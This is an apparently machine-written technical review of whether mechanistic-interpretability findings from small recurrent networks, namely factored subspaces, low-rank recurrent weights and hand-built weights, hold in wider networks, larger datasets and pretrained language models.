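# Do interpretability findings from small single-layer recurrent networks hold in larger models and on larger datasets?

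## Small recurrent networks and three claims about how they work

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next. Earlier items can affect later outputs only through that vector. Engineers used these networks for text and speech before switching to transformers, the architecture behind most of today's language models. Neuroscientists still train recurrent networks as models of brain circuits.

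Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and internal activity, how it arrives at its outputs. Much of this work on recurrent networks studies very small ones, with one layer and a handful to a few hundred units, trained on a made-up task whose answer the researcher already knows. Nobody deploys such networks, so findings about them matter largely to the extent that they carry over to bigger ones. In presenting *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters each, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that researchers probably won't fully understand language models with billions of parameters until they find it easy to understand models with a few hundred.

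### The update rule, with numbers

ARC writes the rule for its single-layer recurrent networks as

$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\right),\qquad h_0=0,\qquad \text{logits}=W^{oh}h_n.$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, and $h_t$ is the hidden state, a list of $d$ numbers ($d$ is called the hidden size or width). The input matrix $W^{hi}$ maps the input to the $d$ hidden units, and the $d$-by-$d$ recurrent matrix $W^{hh}$ mixes the previous hidden state into the next one. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last of the $n$ inputs, the output matrix $W^{oh}$ turns the final hidden state into one score (a logit) per possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. Other researchers use tanh, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, or add constant terms. Linear networks apply no nonlinear function.

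The network uses the same weights at every step, so we can unroll it, meaning draw it as a chain of $n$ identical blocks. For a long sequence, the unrolled network looks like a deep network whose layers all share their weights.

In one example with $d=2$, ARC wrote the weights by hand. The input matrix is the single column (+1, −1). The recurrent matrix has rows (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). The output matrix is the negative of the recurrent matrix, with rows (+1, −1) and (−1, +1).

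The task is to point to the second-largest number in the sequence. In a sequence of two, this is the smaller number, so if the input is 3 followed by 1, the network should point to the 1.

At the first step the hidden state is zero, so only the input contributes. 3 times (+1, −1) gives (3, −3), and ReLU leaves (3, 0). At the second step the recurrent matrix turns (3, 0) into (−3, 3). The new input adds (1, −1), which gives (−2, 2), and ReLU leaves (0, 2). The output matrix then produces the scores −2 and 2. The second score is higher, which is correct because the second number, 1, is the smaller.

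This works for every pair of unequal numbers. After step one, the first unit minus the second equals the first input, whether that input was positive or negative. The recurrent matrix uses only this difference, so at step two the network compares the two inputs directly.

With one input and $m$ outputs, the three matrices hold $d$, $d^2$ and $md$ weights. For ten outputs:

| Width $d$ | Input weights | Recurrent weights | Output weights | Total | Recurrent share |
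|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 256 | 160 | 432 | 59% |
| 128 | 128 | 16,384 | 1,280 | 17,792 | 92% |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 10,240 | 1,059,840 | 99% |

Doubling a network's width doubles the number of input and output weights and quadruples the number of recurrent weights, so explaining the weights of a wide network mostly means explaining its recurrent matrix.

### Effective dimension and rank

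Hidden states recorded over many inputs and steps form a cloud of points in $d$ dimensions. The first principal component is the direction along which the cloud varies most. Each later component, up to the $d$-th, is the direction at right angles to all earlier ones that captures the most remaining variance. The effective dimension is the number of components needed to reach a stated share of the total variance. If four components account for 60, 30, 6 and 4 per cent, the effective dimension is two at a 90 per cent threshold and three at 95 per cent, so the figure is hard to interpret without its threshold.

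In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied this measure to an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps) trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The top two or three components explained about 90 per cent of the variance in its activity. Before training, the same kind of network spread its activity over far more components.

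Rank describes a network's weights, unlike effective dimension, which describes its activity. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. An outer product is the matrix made by multiplying a column by a row. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. ARC's recurrent matrix above is the column (−1, +1) times the row (+1, −1), so its rank is one. Applying it to a hidden state means taking the state's inner product with (+1, −1), which is the first unit's value minus the second's, and multiplying (−1, +1) by the result.

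In general a recurrent matrix of rank $R$ has the form $W^{hh}=MN^{\top}$, where $M$ and $N$ each have $d$ rows and $R$ columns. *JEDI* (2026), a method for inferring recurrent weights from recordings of neurons, imposes this form to cut down the number of matrices that could explain the same recording. Written out,

$$W^{hh}h=\sum_{i=1}^{R}m_i\,(n_i\cdot h),$$

so the past reaches the next step through $R$ numbers only. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) has a compact case, a rank-2 network that stores two bits and so has to keep four states apart (00, 01, 10 and 11). The saving in weights can be large. At width 1,024 a rank-2 matrix takes 4,096 numbers to write down, against more than a million for an unrestricted one.

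Training seldom produces a matrix of exactly low rank. ARC also trained a network of the same shape as the hand-written one. After its units are rescaled, the diagonal entries of its 2×2 recurrent matrix lie between −1 and 0 and the off-diagonal entries are at least 1. Such a matrix has rank one only if all four entries have absolute value exactly 1. Low-rank claims about trained networks are therefore approximate. Such a claim means that the matrix is close to a low-rank one and that the difference does not matter, and the second part needs a separate test.

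A low effective dimension also does not imply a low rank. For example, if the recurrent matrix of a linear network is the identity, it has full rank $d$ and passes every hidden state on unchanged. But if each input is a single number, the hidden state stays on one line. Inferring a low effective dimension from a low rank is safer, but only in linear networks. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) notes that with a rank-one recurrent matrix, the hidden state stays in the span of two vectors. With a ReLU or tanh, the hidden state can leave that plane and span more dimensions.

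### The three claims

The claim of factor structure concerns data that come from several parallel processes, called data factors, each with its own hidden condition. To predict well, a network has to track how probable the conditions are, given the input so far. If there are two factors with three possible conditions each, the network could track all nine combinations, which takes eight free numbers because the probabilities sum to one. Or it could track each factor separately, which takes two free numbers per factor, or four in total.

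Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, state this for any number of factors. If factor $i$ has $k_i$ latent dimensions, a joint representation needs $(\prod_i k_i)-1$ dimensions and a factored one needs $\sum_i(k_i-1)$. For the five three-dimensional factors in their experiments, the joint representation needs 242 dimensions and the factored one needs 10. (At the 95 per cent threshold, the joint representation would have an effective dimension of 135.) The claim about a network is that its hidden state is factored, with one subspace per factor, all at right angles to each other. Factoring loses no information when the factors are conditionally independent, meaning that once the observed output is known, each factor's hidden condition evolves independently of the others. Their main experiments used transformers, but the definition applies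 to any network with a vector of activity.

The claim of few inner products says that the recurrent matrix acts as if its rank were some $R$ far below $d$.

The claim of analytic construction is that a formula or an explicit procedure, without gradient descent, yields weights that do the task. The weak reading requires only that the constructed network solve the task, while the strong reading also requires the formula to give the weights that training finds, perhaps after a change of coordinates. Weak constructions have a long history. One example is Minsky's construction, which builds a finite-state machine out of a recurrent network and is covered in the lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024). Because a task usually has many solutions, a working formula is not by itself evidence about what a trained network does.

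Each of the three claims can be true without the other two. Suppose gradient descent produced a linear recurrent network with four units. The first two units track one factor, the last two track another, and the recurrent matrix rotates each pair within its own plane. The factors have separate subspaces, but the recurrent matrix has rank four, the highest possible, and nobody wrote down the weights in advance.

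A real network can have few inner products without the other properties. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained a single-layer tanh network with 20 units to add numbers in base 4, digit by digit. Six units were active, but only one of them fed back into the layer, so the recurrent matrix has only one column with sizeable weights and a rank close to one. That unit presumably holds the carry, the only information that addition needs from earlier digits. The carry is also the only hidden condition, so there is nothing to factor. The weights came from training, which favoured this outcome because a penalty on their size drove unneeded ones to zero.

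An example of analytic construction alone is a network of three units that pass a 1 around a ring, and so count time steps modulo 3. Its weights can be written down by hand, but its recurrent matrix has full rank and there is only one factor.

A network can also be interpretable without low-dimensional activity. *Input Switched Affine Networks* (Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes a recurrent network without any ReLU or tanh, in which each input character selects its own recurrent matrix. The main network had 216 units, 27 recurrent matrices and 1,271,619 parameters, and it predicted the next character of Wikipedia text. Because everything between input and score is linear, one can split the scores for any prediction exactly into contributions from each earlier character. Yet the variance of its hidden states was spread more evenly over the principal components than in ordinary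 recurrent networks.

### What grows when a network "scales up"

A single-layer network can still be large if the layer is wide. Foerster and colleagues, for example, compared their design with a one-layer LSTM of 8,192 units and 44 million parameters. Adding a second layer of equal width adds another recurrent matrix and a further $d$-by-$d$ matrix that carries activity from the first layer to the second. Researchers then also have to work out which layer does what.

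A recurrent network can run on longer sequences without any change to its weights. Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained networks on strings of at most about 100 characters and then ran them on strings of a million. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent on the two language-recognition tasks they plotted, while a standard LSTM began to fail at around 300,000 characters on one task and much earlier on the other. They had added noise during training, which drove the units to extreme values and made the internal states stable, so the result applies to networks trained this way and not to small recurrent networks in general.

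A harder task can require the hidden state to use more dimensions, regardless of the network's width. For sorting text into $N$ categories, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes stable states that form a shape of $N-1$ dimensions. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same mechanism, a running tally of sentiment along one line, in networks trained on 11,855 sentences, on 50,000 film reviews and on 500,000 Yelp reviews. This is encouraging evidence that the finding holds on larger datasets, but the networks only had to output one number in each case, and the datasets differ in kind as well as in size.

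Studies often change several of these at once. The three ARC networks in the case study have widths 2, 4 and 16 and sequence lengths 2, 3 and 10, and the number of possible answers equals the sequence length. If an explanation holds for one network but fails for the next, we can't tell from these three networks alone which change was responsible.

The interpretable switched network of Foerster and colleagues matched its rivals when the model grew, but not when the dataset grew too. On Wikipedia text with 80,000 parameters, it did worse than all four rivals, at 1.92 bits per character against 1.83 to 1.89 (lower is better). With 1.28 million parameters, it matched them, at 1.58 against 1.58 to 1.59. On the Billion Word Benchmark, which has a larger corpus and a larger character set, it fell behind again, reaching 1.36 bits per character with 41 million parameters, while the LSTM reached 1.1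 with 44 million.

### Four meanings of "the finding scales"

Someone who says that a finding from a small network scales may mean any of the following.

- The same kind of description still fits the larger network.
- The description stays short, in numbers or in words, as the network grows.
- The method of finding the description stays affordable.
- The description still predicts the network's behaviour accurately.

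The first claim is the easiest to satisfy and can be almost uninformative. A ReLU network without constant terms is piecewise linear at any size, meaning that its input space divides into regions and its output is a linear function within each one. ARC explained its trained two-unit network by checking these regions one at a time. A network of any depth can be described this way, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the description soon becomes longer than the list of weights it was meant to explain, and the work of checking it grows just as fast.

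A low-rank description can fit a network yet leave out part of what makes it accurate. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) cites earlier work for the view that networks trained without any constraint on rank may still rely on a low-rank component. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found such a component in networks trained by reinforcement learning, where a low-rank core produced the dominant pattern of activity. However, the networks also needed higher-rank components to localise accurately and to be robust to inputs with unfamiliar statistics.

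ARC judges an explanation of a network by how well it supports a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from the weights without sampling inputs. By that standard, a 432-parameter network remains unexplained.

### The nearest thing to a single study

No published study appears to establish all three claims for one trained single-layer network. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) offers partial evidence from a network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network's weights have low rank, and its hidden states use only a few frequencies. But frequencies are not data factors in the sense above, and the analysis identifies the structure from the weights after training.

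Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, come closest. They trained networks with 64 and 128 hidden units on four synthetic tasks, using 20 seeds (a seed fixes the random choices of a training run). In each task, the network receives a short series of vectors with entries +1 and −1. After the inputs stop, it must keep producing vectors, each a fixed linear function of the earlier ones. The simplest task is to repeat the series over and over.

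Their theory gives the recurrent matrix explicitly, up to a choice of coordinates. The hidden state is divided into blocks, one per stored vector. At every step, the content of each block shifts to the neighbouring block, and the newly computed vector enters the last block, which the output matrix reads. To test this, they compared the eigenvalues of the learned recurrent matrix in trained networks with those of the formula. An eigenvalue describes how much a matrix stretches and rotates one of its characteristic directions. They compared only the rotation angles, arguing that tanh limits growth anyway.

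The comparison requires the two matrices to have equal rank, which they did in 12 of the 24 combinations of task, width and weight penalty. In those 12, the average error in the angle ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0112. In the eight combinations with the heaviest penalty, the networks learned nothing and stayed at 50 per cent accuracy.

These results partly match the three claims. The blocks are separate subspaces, but they hold inputs from different moments rather than the conditions of parallel processes. The recurrent and output matrices have formulas, but the input matrix has none, because it would have to store each new vector while cancelling the computation that the recurrent matrix is already running. There are also more than a few inner products, since the repetition task needs 64 dimensions. Karuvally and colleagues add that their analysis is mainly linear and that small numerical errors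 can spoil the coordinates in which the blocks become visible.

In the repetition task, width and task size also have opposite effects on how well the theory fits. At width 64, with no weight penalty, the networks reached 97 per cent accuracy without matching the formula. They had no spare dimensions, so they stored the series in a lower-rank solution, which the theory does not cover. At width 128, accuracy was 100 per cent and the error in the angle was 0.0005, so the theory explained the larger network. A longer series or longer vectors would require more than 64 dimensions and use up the spare ones again.

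## Factor structure: one subspace for each part of the data

Joint and factored representations already differ when there are only two data factors, A and B, each either on or off. Let $p$ be the probability, given the input so far, that A is on, and $q$ the probability that B is on. A factored representation holds $p$ and $q$. A joint representation holds the probabilities of the four combinations:

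$$pq,\qquad p(1-q),\qquad (1-p)q,\qquad (1-p)(1-q).$$

The four probabilities sum to one, so they vary in three dimensions. Two dimensions carry $p$ and $q$, and the third carries the product $pq$. If A and B are independent, the product adds no information, but the four probabilities still trace out a curved surface as $p$ and $q$ vary, and covering it takes three principal components. Counting components can therefore help show which representation a network uses.

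The same reasoning explains the 242 joint dimensions in Shai and colleagues' five-factor experiment. Up to a change of coordinates, each dimension is a product with at most one of the two free numbers from each factor. Each factor therefore has three options, which gives $3^5=243$ products, or 242 without the one that uses no factor. Ten of these ($5\times 2$) are the separate beliefs, and the other 232 are products of numbers from two or more factors.

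### When separate beliefs are enough

Let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entries give the probability of moving from one hidden condition to another while emitting the token $x$. If the row vector $\eta$ holds the current beliefs, then after seeing $x$ the beliefs become

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. The factors are conditionally independent if, for every token,

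$$T^{(x)}=T_1^{(x)}\otimes T_2^{(x)}\otimes\cdots\otimes T_N^{(x)}.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next. For two factors whose beliefs start out as a product, the numerator of the update is

$$(\eta_1\otimes\eta_2)\,(T_1^{(x)}\otimes T_2^{(x)})=(\eta_1T_1^{(x)})\otimes(\eta_2T_2^{(x)}).$$

Each factor's belief changes through its own matrix, and the joint belief remains a product of the separate beliefs, so the separate beliefs are sufficient at every later step. This condition is weaker than full independence, because one factor may react to another's output as long as the observed token reveals that output.

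Noise breaks the condition. Suppose A and B are each on with probability one half, and a token reports the state of both. Half the time the report is accurate, and otherwise it is chosen at random from the four possible reports. After the report "both on", the probability that both are on is 62.5 per cent, and each of the other three combinations has probability 12.5 per cent. A and B are therefore each on with probability 75 per cent. A network that stores only these two numbers would put the chance of "both on" at 75 per cent of 75 per cent, or about 56 per cent. If A then turns out to be off, the report must have been noise, and the probability that B is on should return to 50 per cent. The factored representation leaves it at 75 per cent because it does not store the dependence between A and B.

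### What transformers learned

Shai and colleagues generated training sequences from five small random processes running in parallel. Three were copies of Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. Two were copies of Bloch Walk, which emits one of four symbols. No finite set of hidden states can generate Bloch Walk, but a three-dimensional vector can track it as a belief vector tracks Mess3. The five symbols at each step determined one token, so there were $3^3\times4^2=432$ possible tokens, or 433 with a marker for the start of a sequence. The token numbering did not reveal to the network that each token had five parts.

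The main transformer had four layers, three attention heads and a width of 120, and processed sequences of eight tokens. Before training, it took about 100 components to explain 95 per cent of the variance in its activity. The number fell below ten early in training, then settled at 11.

The alternative to factoring needs 242 dimensions, which a transformer of width 120 doesn't have, so this run alone can't show that training favours factoring when both are possible. Other runs used widths of up to 480, which is enough for either, and their results were also close to the factored prediction. Longer sequences, of 33 and 101 tokens, made no meaningful difference.

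A low dimension does not prove that each factor has its own subspace. Linear regression recovered the beliefs about all five factors from the activity, but it could also have done so if the subspaces overlapped. Shai and colleagues therefore devised the vary-one test. For each factor, they held the other four factors' symbols fixed, varied that factor's symbols, and subtracted the mean activity for each fixed setting. The remaining variation comes from that one factor, and the leading principal components of this variation define the factor's subspace.

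If the five subspaces are orthogonal, their dimensions should add up to the dimension of all the vary-one data pooled. After training, the sum was 14 and the pooled dimension was 12, so the subspaces were nearly orthogonal. A second measure, the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, dropped markedly for all ten pairs of factors. It dropped only in the first two components of each factor, which matches the prediction of two dimensions per factor. The test requires independent factors, because otherwise it's impossible to vary one factor while holding the others fixed. In a separate run, where each factor's behaviour depended on the symbol from the factor before it, the effective dimension fell to 10.

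Part of this result may come from the output layer. When factors are independent, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The network's scores have to match these logarithms up to a constant, and they are a linear function of the final activity after a normalisation step. Final activity that is a sum of one part for each factor suits such an output, whatever happens in earlier layers. But factoring also appeared at the input, where the learned table that turns tokens into vectors had only about 12 sizeable dimensions, two for each three-symbol alphabet and three for each four-symbol one.

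To test what happens when factoring reduces accuracy, Shai and colleagues replaced tokens with random ones at rates from 0.1 to 50 per cent. At every rate, the effective dimension first fell to about ten within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5 per cent noise, the variance curves stayed close to those of the noiseless run. At 10 per cent and above, the networks gradually added dimensions and recovered some of the information that separate beliefs leave out.

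They conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning that training tends towards factored solutions even when others predict better. Another, simpler explanation is that gradient descent often learns the largest improvements in prediction first, and the separate beliefs probably account for most of the achievable improvement. Training on data in which the correlations between factors matter more for prediction than the factors themselves would help distinguish these explanations.

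### What recurrent networks learned

Shai and colleagues repeated the experiment with independent factors on plain recurrent networks and LSTMs. These networks had two layers, so even this experiment did not test single-layer networks.

| Network | Width | Room for 242 dimensions? | Components for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 120 | No | 11 |
| Plain recurrent | 32 | No | About 10 |
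| Plain recurrent | 64 | No | About 16 |
| Plain recurrent | 256 | Yes | No figure given; curve much closer to factored than to joint |
| LSTM | 32 | No | More than 10; curve like that of a plain network about twice as wide |

At width 32, the plain recurrent network reproduced the transformer result. At width 64, the cumulative variance curve was smoother, with a longer tail and no sharp bend at ten components. The joint representation would need 135 components to reach 95 per cent of the variance, so it would have fitted at width 256, but the network did not appear to use it even then.

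Regression recovered all five factors in every recurrent network tested, so the beliefs remained linearly readable at every width tested. The evidence was weaker for the stronger claim that the hidden state contains the ten predicted dimensions and almost nothing else. Shai and colleagues write in their conclusion that recurrent networks also learn these factored representations, but in their results section they write more cautiously that the findings "partially generalize".

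It is unclear what the six or so extra components at width 64 contain. They could hold products of beliefs, which would be a partial move towards a joint representation. They could also hold a second copy of some belief, traces of old tokens that no longer matter, or the effect of a subspace that the nonlinear function has bent. Only the first would count against factoring as such. A vary-one test could narrow this down, but for the recurrent networks they report only variance curves and regressions. (These describe activity, so they also leave the rank of the recurrent matrix open.)

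Recurrent networks trained on memory tasks provide some independent support. *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models* (2019) reports that elapsed time and other task information occupy orthogonal subspaces. In *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021), networks that had to report the orientations of two lines shown one after the other stored the two orientations in orthogonal subspaces. However, both lines arrived through the same input channel, and the network moved the first orientation into a different subspace while receiving the second. A factor's subspace can therefore depend on the time step, and a principal component analysis that pools all steps would count the old and new subspaces together.

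Other work suggests that flat, orthogonal subspaces are only an approximation. The working-memory network in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) stored its items on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, that was unevenly curved and changed shape during recall. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) used more realistic inputs, passing images of objects through a vision network into a recurrent one. In most models, the recurrent network represented the values of a feature less orthogonally than the vision network did, so a recurrent network's hidden state does not necessarily preserve the orthogonality of its inputs.

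### Would larger networks factor more?

Shai and colleagues think it plausible that factoring extends to much larger models. In a footnote they argue that frontier models will be under "extreme pressure to factor", since without the saving in dimensions a network of finite width could represent very little of what its training data contain. For this to help interpretability, four things have to be true:

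- The training data come from many parts that are close to conditionally independent.
- A joint representation of those parts would need more dimensions than the network has.
- A shortage of dimensions leads training to a factored representation.
- The resulting subspaces are distinct enough for researchers to study separately.

Natural text doesn't come with a list of its factors, so nobody can check directly whether they are conditionally independent. There is also reason to doubt that they are, because text leaves out most of the process that produced it. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri et al., 2026) studied the effect of such omissions using data from small random machines, called agents, each with a memory and each reacting to the other's outputs. Exact beliefs factored and took 8 dimensions when the training sequence contained both agents' outputs, but took about 22 when it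 left out one agent's.

Transformers trained on these sequences also needed more components when one agent was hidden. Averaged over five versions of the process, they needed 16 with full observation and 27 with one agent hidden, and the number rose in all ten paired comparisons. Hiding part of a process can therefore destroy its factor structure, even though the hidden part still influences everything that follows.

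Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two observed variables can be written as two agents in a feedback loop. They note that the advantage of factoring depends on the factors being small. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it places no useful limit on how much memory the agents need, and factoring saves little if one agent has to store nearly everything.

There is strong reason to think that a joint representation of many factors would not fit even in a large network. Eight three-state factors would need 6,560 joint dimensions, already too many for a network of width 4,096, and ten would need 59,048. These counts somewhat overstate the shortage, because a network can drop dimensions with little variance, but the exponential growth soon outweighs such savings.

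A shortage of space is not necessary for factoring, since the wide transformers factored when they had plenty of room. The recurrent results are harder to interpret. The narrowest network matched the factored prediction best, as one would expect if limited space forced networks to factor. But at width 64, the network's curve already matched the prediction less closely, even though the network still had far too little room for a joint representation. It had 54 more units than the ten dimensions it needed for a factored representation, and it seems to have used some of them.

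So the relevant comparison may be between the width and the factored dimension. Large language models are much wider than these networks, but their data presumably also contain far more factors, and it is unclear from the argument which grows faster. Shai and colleagues used five factors at every width, so we can't tell from their recurrent runs either.

Ehrlich and colleagues varied the number of factors, but only in transformers. In their test process, each agent passes its output to the next. Each agent has nine hidden conditions, so representing $N$ agents takes $9^N-1$ dimensions jointly or $8N$ if factored. For three, four and five agents, it took 19, 52 and 124 components to capture 95 per cent of the variance in the exact joint beliefs. The number of components the transformers needed was within one of the factored prediction each time. This is good evidence that factoring persists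 when the number of factors increases modestly, at least when the training data reveal every agent's behaviour.

### More factors than the hidden state has room for

The fourth requirement, distinct subspaces, conflicts with the shortage of dimensions that is supposed to produce factoring. A hidden state of width $d$ can hold at most $d/2$ mutually orthogonal planes. If the data contain more two-dimensional factors than that, the network has to leave some out or let their subspaces overlap.

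Interpretability researchers call the second option superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another. When features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active, they seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm.

Memory makes the crowding worse in recurrent networks. In *The Computational Role of Complex Representations in RNNs*, Sharma (2025) analysed a task in which the network must repeat each input after a delay of $k$ steps. In a linear recurrent network, an input that arrived $s$ steps ago lies along the direction $(W^{hh})^sW^{hi}$, so even a single input feature occupies a new direction at every step until the network outputs it. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a network that holds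 $n$ features through a delay of $\tau$ steps must represent $n(\tau+1)$ pairs of feature and age.

Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) developed this work further in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, their two-unit networks maintained fewer features when each had to be remembered for longer: five with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with longer delays. For delays of zero to three steps, that makes five, six, six and four feature-age pairs in two dimensions.

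The best arrangement of these directions also depends on the nonlinear function and the data. A feature that points away from the output direction causes no error when it occurs alone if the output passes through a ReLU. Sharma found that networks therefore pack most of the task-relevant features into one half of the space when inputs are sparse enough. The best arrangement is different for denser inputs. A description of a small network's subspaces may therefore not hold on new data, even if the width stays the same.

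This is consistent with the results of Shai and colleagues, whose narrowest recurrent network had 32 units for ten dimensions. But their clean subspaces come from a setting without crowding, whereas their argument about frontier models assumes severe crowding. Under severe crowding, a network could still add up separate contributions from each factor, but the contributions would no longer lie at right angles. Effective dimension would also become unreliable, because measures based on variance cannot count features in superposition, as Ehrlich and colleagues point out.

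### The fractured-representation critique

A separate objection applies even when there is plenty of room. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that gradient descent tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. A fractured representation splits the information about one thing into redundant pieces. In an entangled one, behaviours that should be independent influence each other. The paper disputes the common belief that representations improve as networks scale up, and argues that studying single neurons or small groups of them draws attention away from problems in the network as a whole.

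*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) applies the idea to data that do divide cleanly into parts. Training can still produce an entangled representation, and ordinary tests will mostly miss it, because two networks can give the same outputs until someone intervenes on them.

The transformer experiments count against a sweeping version of this critique, since the models learned five hidden parts of the data without any help. Shai and colleagues say their work is reason for optimism about representations. However, they built their data from clean parts and measured activity without intervening on it. The smoother curves of the wider recurrent networks are also compatible with some fracturing, since redundant copies of a belief in different directions would add components.

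Ehrlich and colleagues ran the missing intervention on transformers. They replaced the activity that encoded the belief about one agent with the activity for a belief taken from another sequence, then compared the network's predictions with an exact calculation using the substituted belief. The replacement closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the result of an edit with no effect and the exact predictions, so in this case the separate subspaces did affect what the network predicted. The method worked better on some processes than on others, and they did not apply it to recurrent networks.

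### Overlapping subspaces in pretrained language models

Beliefs about hidden conditions also determine the probabilities of the next token, which further complicates interventions on beliefs. In the five-factor experiment, the belief about each factor corresponded one-to-one with the probabilities of that factor's next symbol, so an apparent belief subspace might represent only next-token predictions.

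*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this problem in pretrained models by steering activity along a direction that changes the belief but not the next-token probabilities. This steering had a distinctive effect on the model's representations, which suggests that the belief subspace contains more than the next-token prediction.

In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) tested whether pretrained models separate two variables that change at the same time. They wrote documents of short sentences that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. The two variables, or timers, were the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic change. They ran ten pretrained transformers on the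 documents and examined each model's middle layer.

A linear decoder identified the language timer with 84 to 96 per cent accuracy and the topic timer with 40 to 53 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent. For each timer, Zhang and Marin-Llobet then found the plane through the average activity for its three values, removed that plane, and trained a new decoder on the remaining activity. Removing the language plane eliminated 84 per cent of the language timer's above-chance accuracy, compared with 1.6 per cent when they removed the topic plane. For the topic timer, removing the topic plane eliminated 57 per cent and removing the language plane 2.8 per cent.

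The two planes were not orthogonal. The smaller angle between them averaged 54 degrees, compared with about 80 degrees for unrelated planes in the same space, and each plane carried some information about the other timer. The planes overlapped mainly along one shared direction. Removing that direction raised the angle between the remaining directions to 78 degrees.

The timers' contributions were nevertheless nearly additive. Two timers with three values each have nine combinations, and the average activity for these can vary in eight dimensions. If the contributions add, four dimensions are enough, and the other four describe interactions between the timers. Shuffling the labels spread the variance evenly across the eight dimensions, so interactions accounted for about 50 per cent of it. In the models, interactions accounted for 10 per cent on average, and sampling error alone would have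 produced about half of that.

This separation weakened somewhat as the timers took on more values. In four models with timers of 3 to 51 values, the number of dimensions per timer rose from about two to four. Removing a different timer's subspace lowered the decoder's performance by 0.15 per cent with 3 values and 4.9 per cent with 51, while removing the subspace of the timer being decoded lowered it by about 85 per cent in both cases. In five versions of the language model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, interactions accounted for 12 to 16 per cent of the variance, with no steady trend as model size increased. This is some evidence against the idea that larger models separate variables more sharply, though it covers only two variables and one family of models.

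Zhang and Marin-Llobet also checked whether the models use these planes. The position in the switching schedule affected the probability each model gave to an English or a German continuation. But when they shifted the activity so that the decoder read a language timer of two instead of one, the continuations did not change consistently. Compared with an equally large shift along the topic timer's plane, the effect was positive in five models and negative in the other five. They tested only this one shift, at one layer and one position, so the models may use the timers in a way the experiment missed. The planes describe well what a decoder can read from the activity, but it remains unclear whether they also describe how the models choose the next word.

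## Recurrent weights that act through a few inner products

Low rank has more theoretical support than factor structure with respect to width, because the description of a low-rank network barely depends on its number of units.

### From d units to R numbers

A recurrent matrix of rank $R$ passes on the past through only $R$ inner products. To compare networks of different widths, write the matrix with a factor of $1/d$, which turns sums over units into averages:

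$$W^{hh}=\frac1d\sum_{r=1}^{R}m_r\,n_r^{\top}.$$

Now give the averaged inner products a name,

$$\kappa_r(t)=\frac1d\,n_r\cdot h_t .$$

With one input, whose weights form the vector $w$, and a nonlinear function $\varphi$, the update rule becomes

$$h_{t+1}=\varphi\Big(\sum_r m_r\,\kappa_r(t)+w\,x_t\Big).$$

Two hidden states may differ in every unit, but if their $R$ inner products agree, the next state is the same. Taking the inner product of both sides with $n_s$ gives

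$$\kappa_s(t+1)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}n_{s,i}\;\varphi\Big(\sum_r m_{r,i}\,\kappa_r(t)+w_i\,x_t\Big).$$

The right-hand side depends only on the old $\kappa$'s and the new input, so the $R$ numbers can be updated without the full hidden state. This is exact for every width and every $\varphi$.

A low-rank network can carry forward only a few numbers, but it can use them in complicated ways. *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* (Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, 2022) cites a proof that rank-$R$ networks can approximate any $R$-dimensional dynamical system. Doing so may take many units.

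### How long a memory lasts

Suppose a linear network with $R=1$ has four units, with $m=(1,1,1,1)$ and $w=(4,0,0,0)$. Its input is a single 1 followed by zeros, so the first hidden state is $(4,0,0,0)$. If $n=(1,1,1,-1)$, then $\kappa=4/4=1$, and the next hidden state is $\kappa m=(1,1,1,1)$. The inner product of that state with $n$ is 2, so $\kappa$ falls to $2/4=0.5$ and halves again at every later step.

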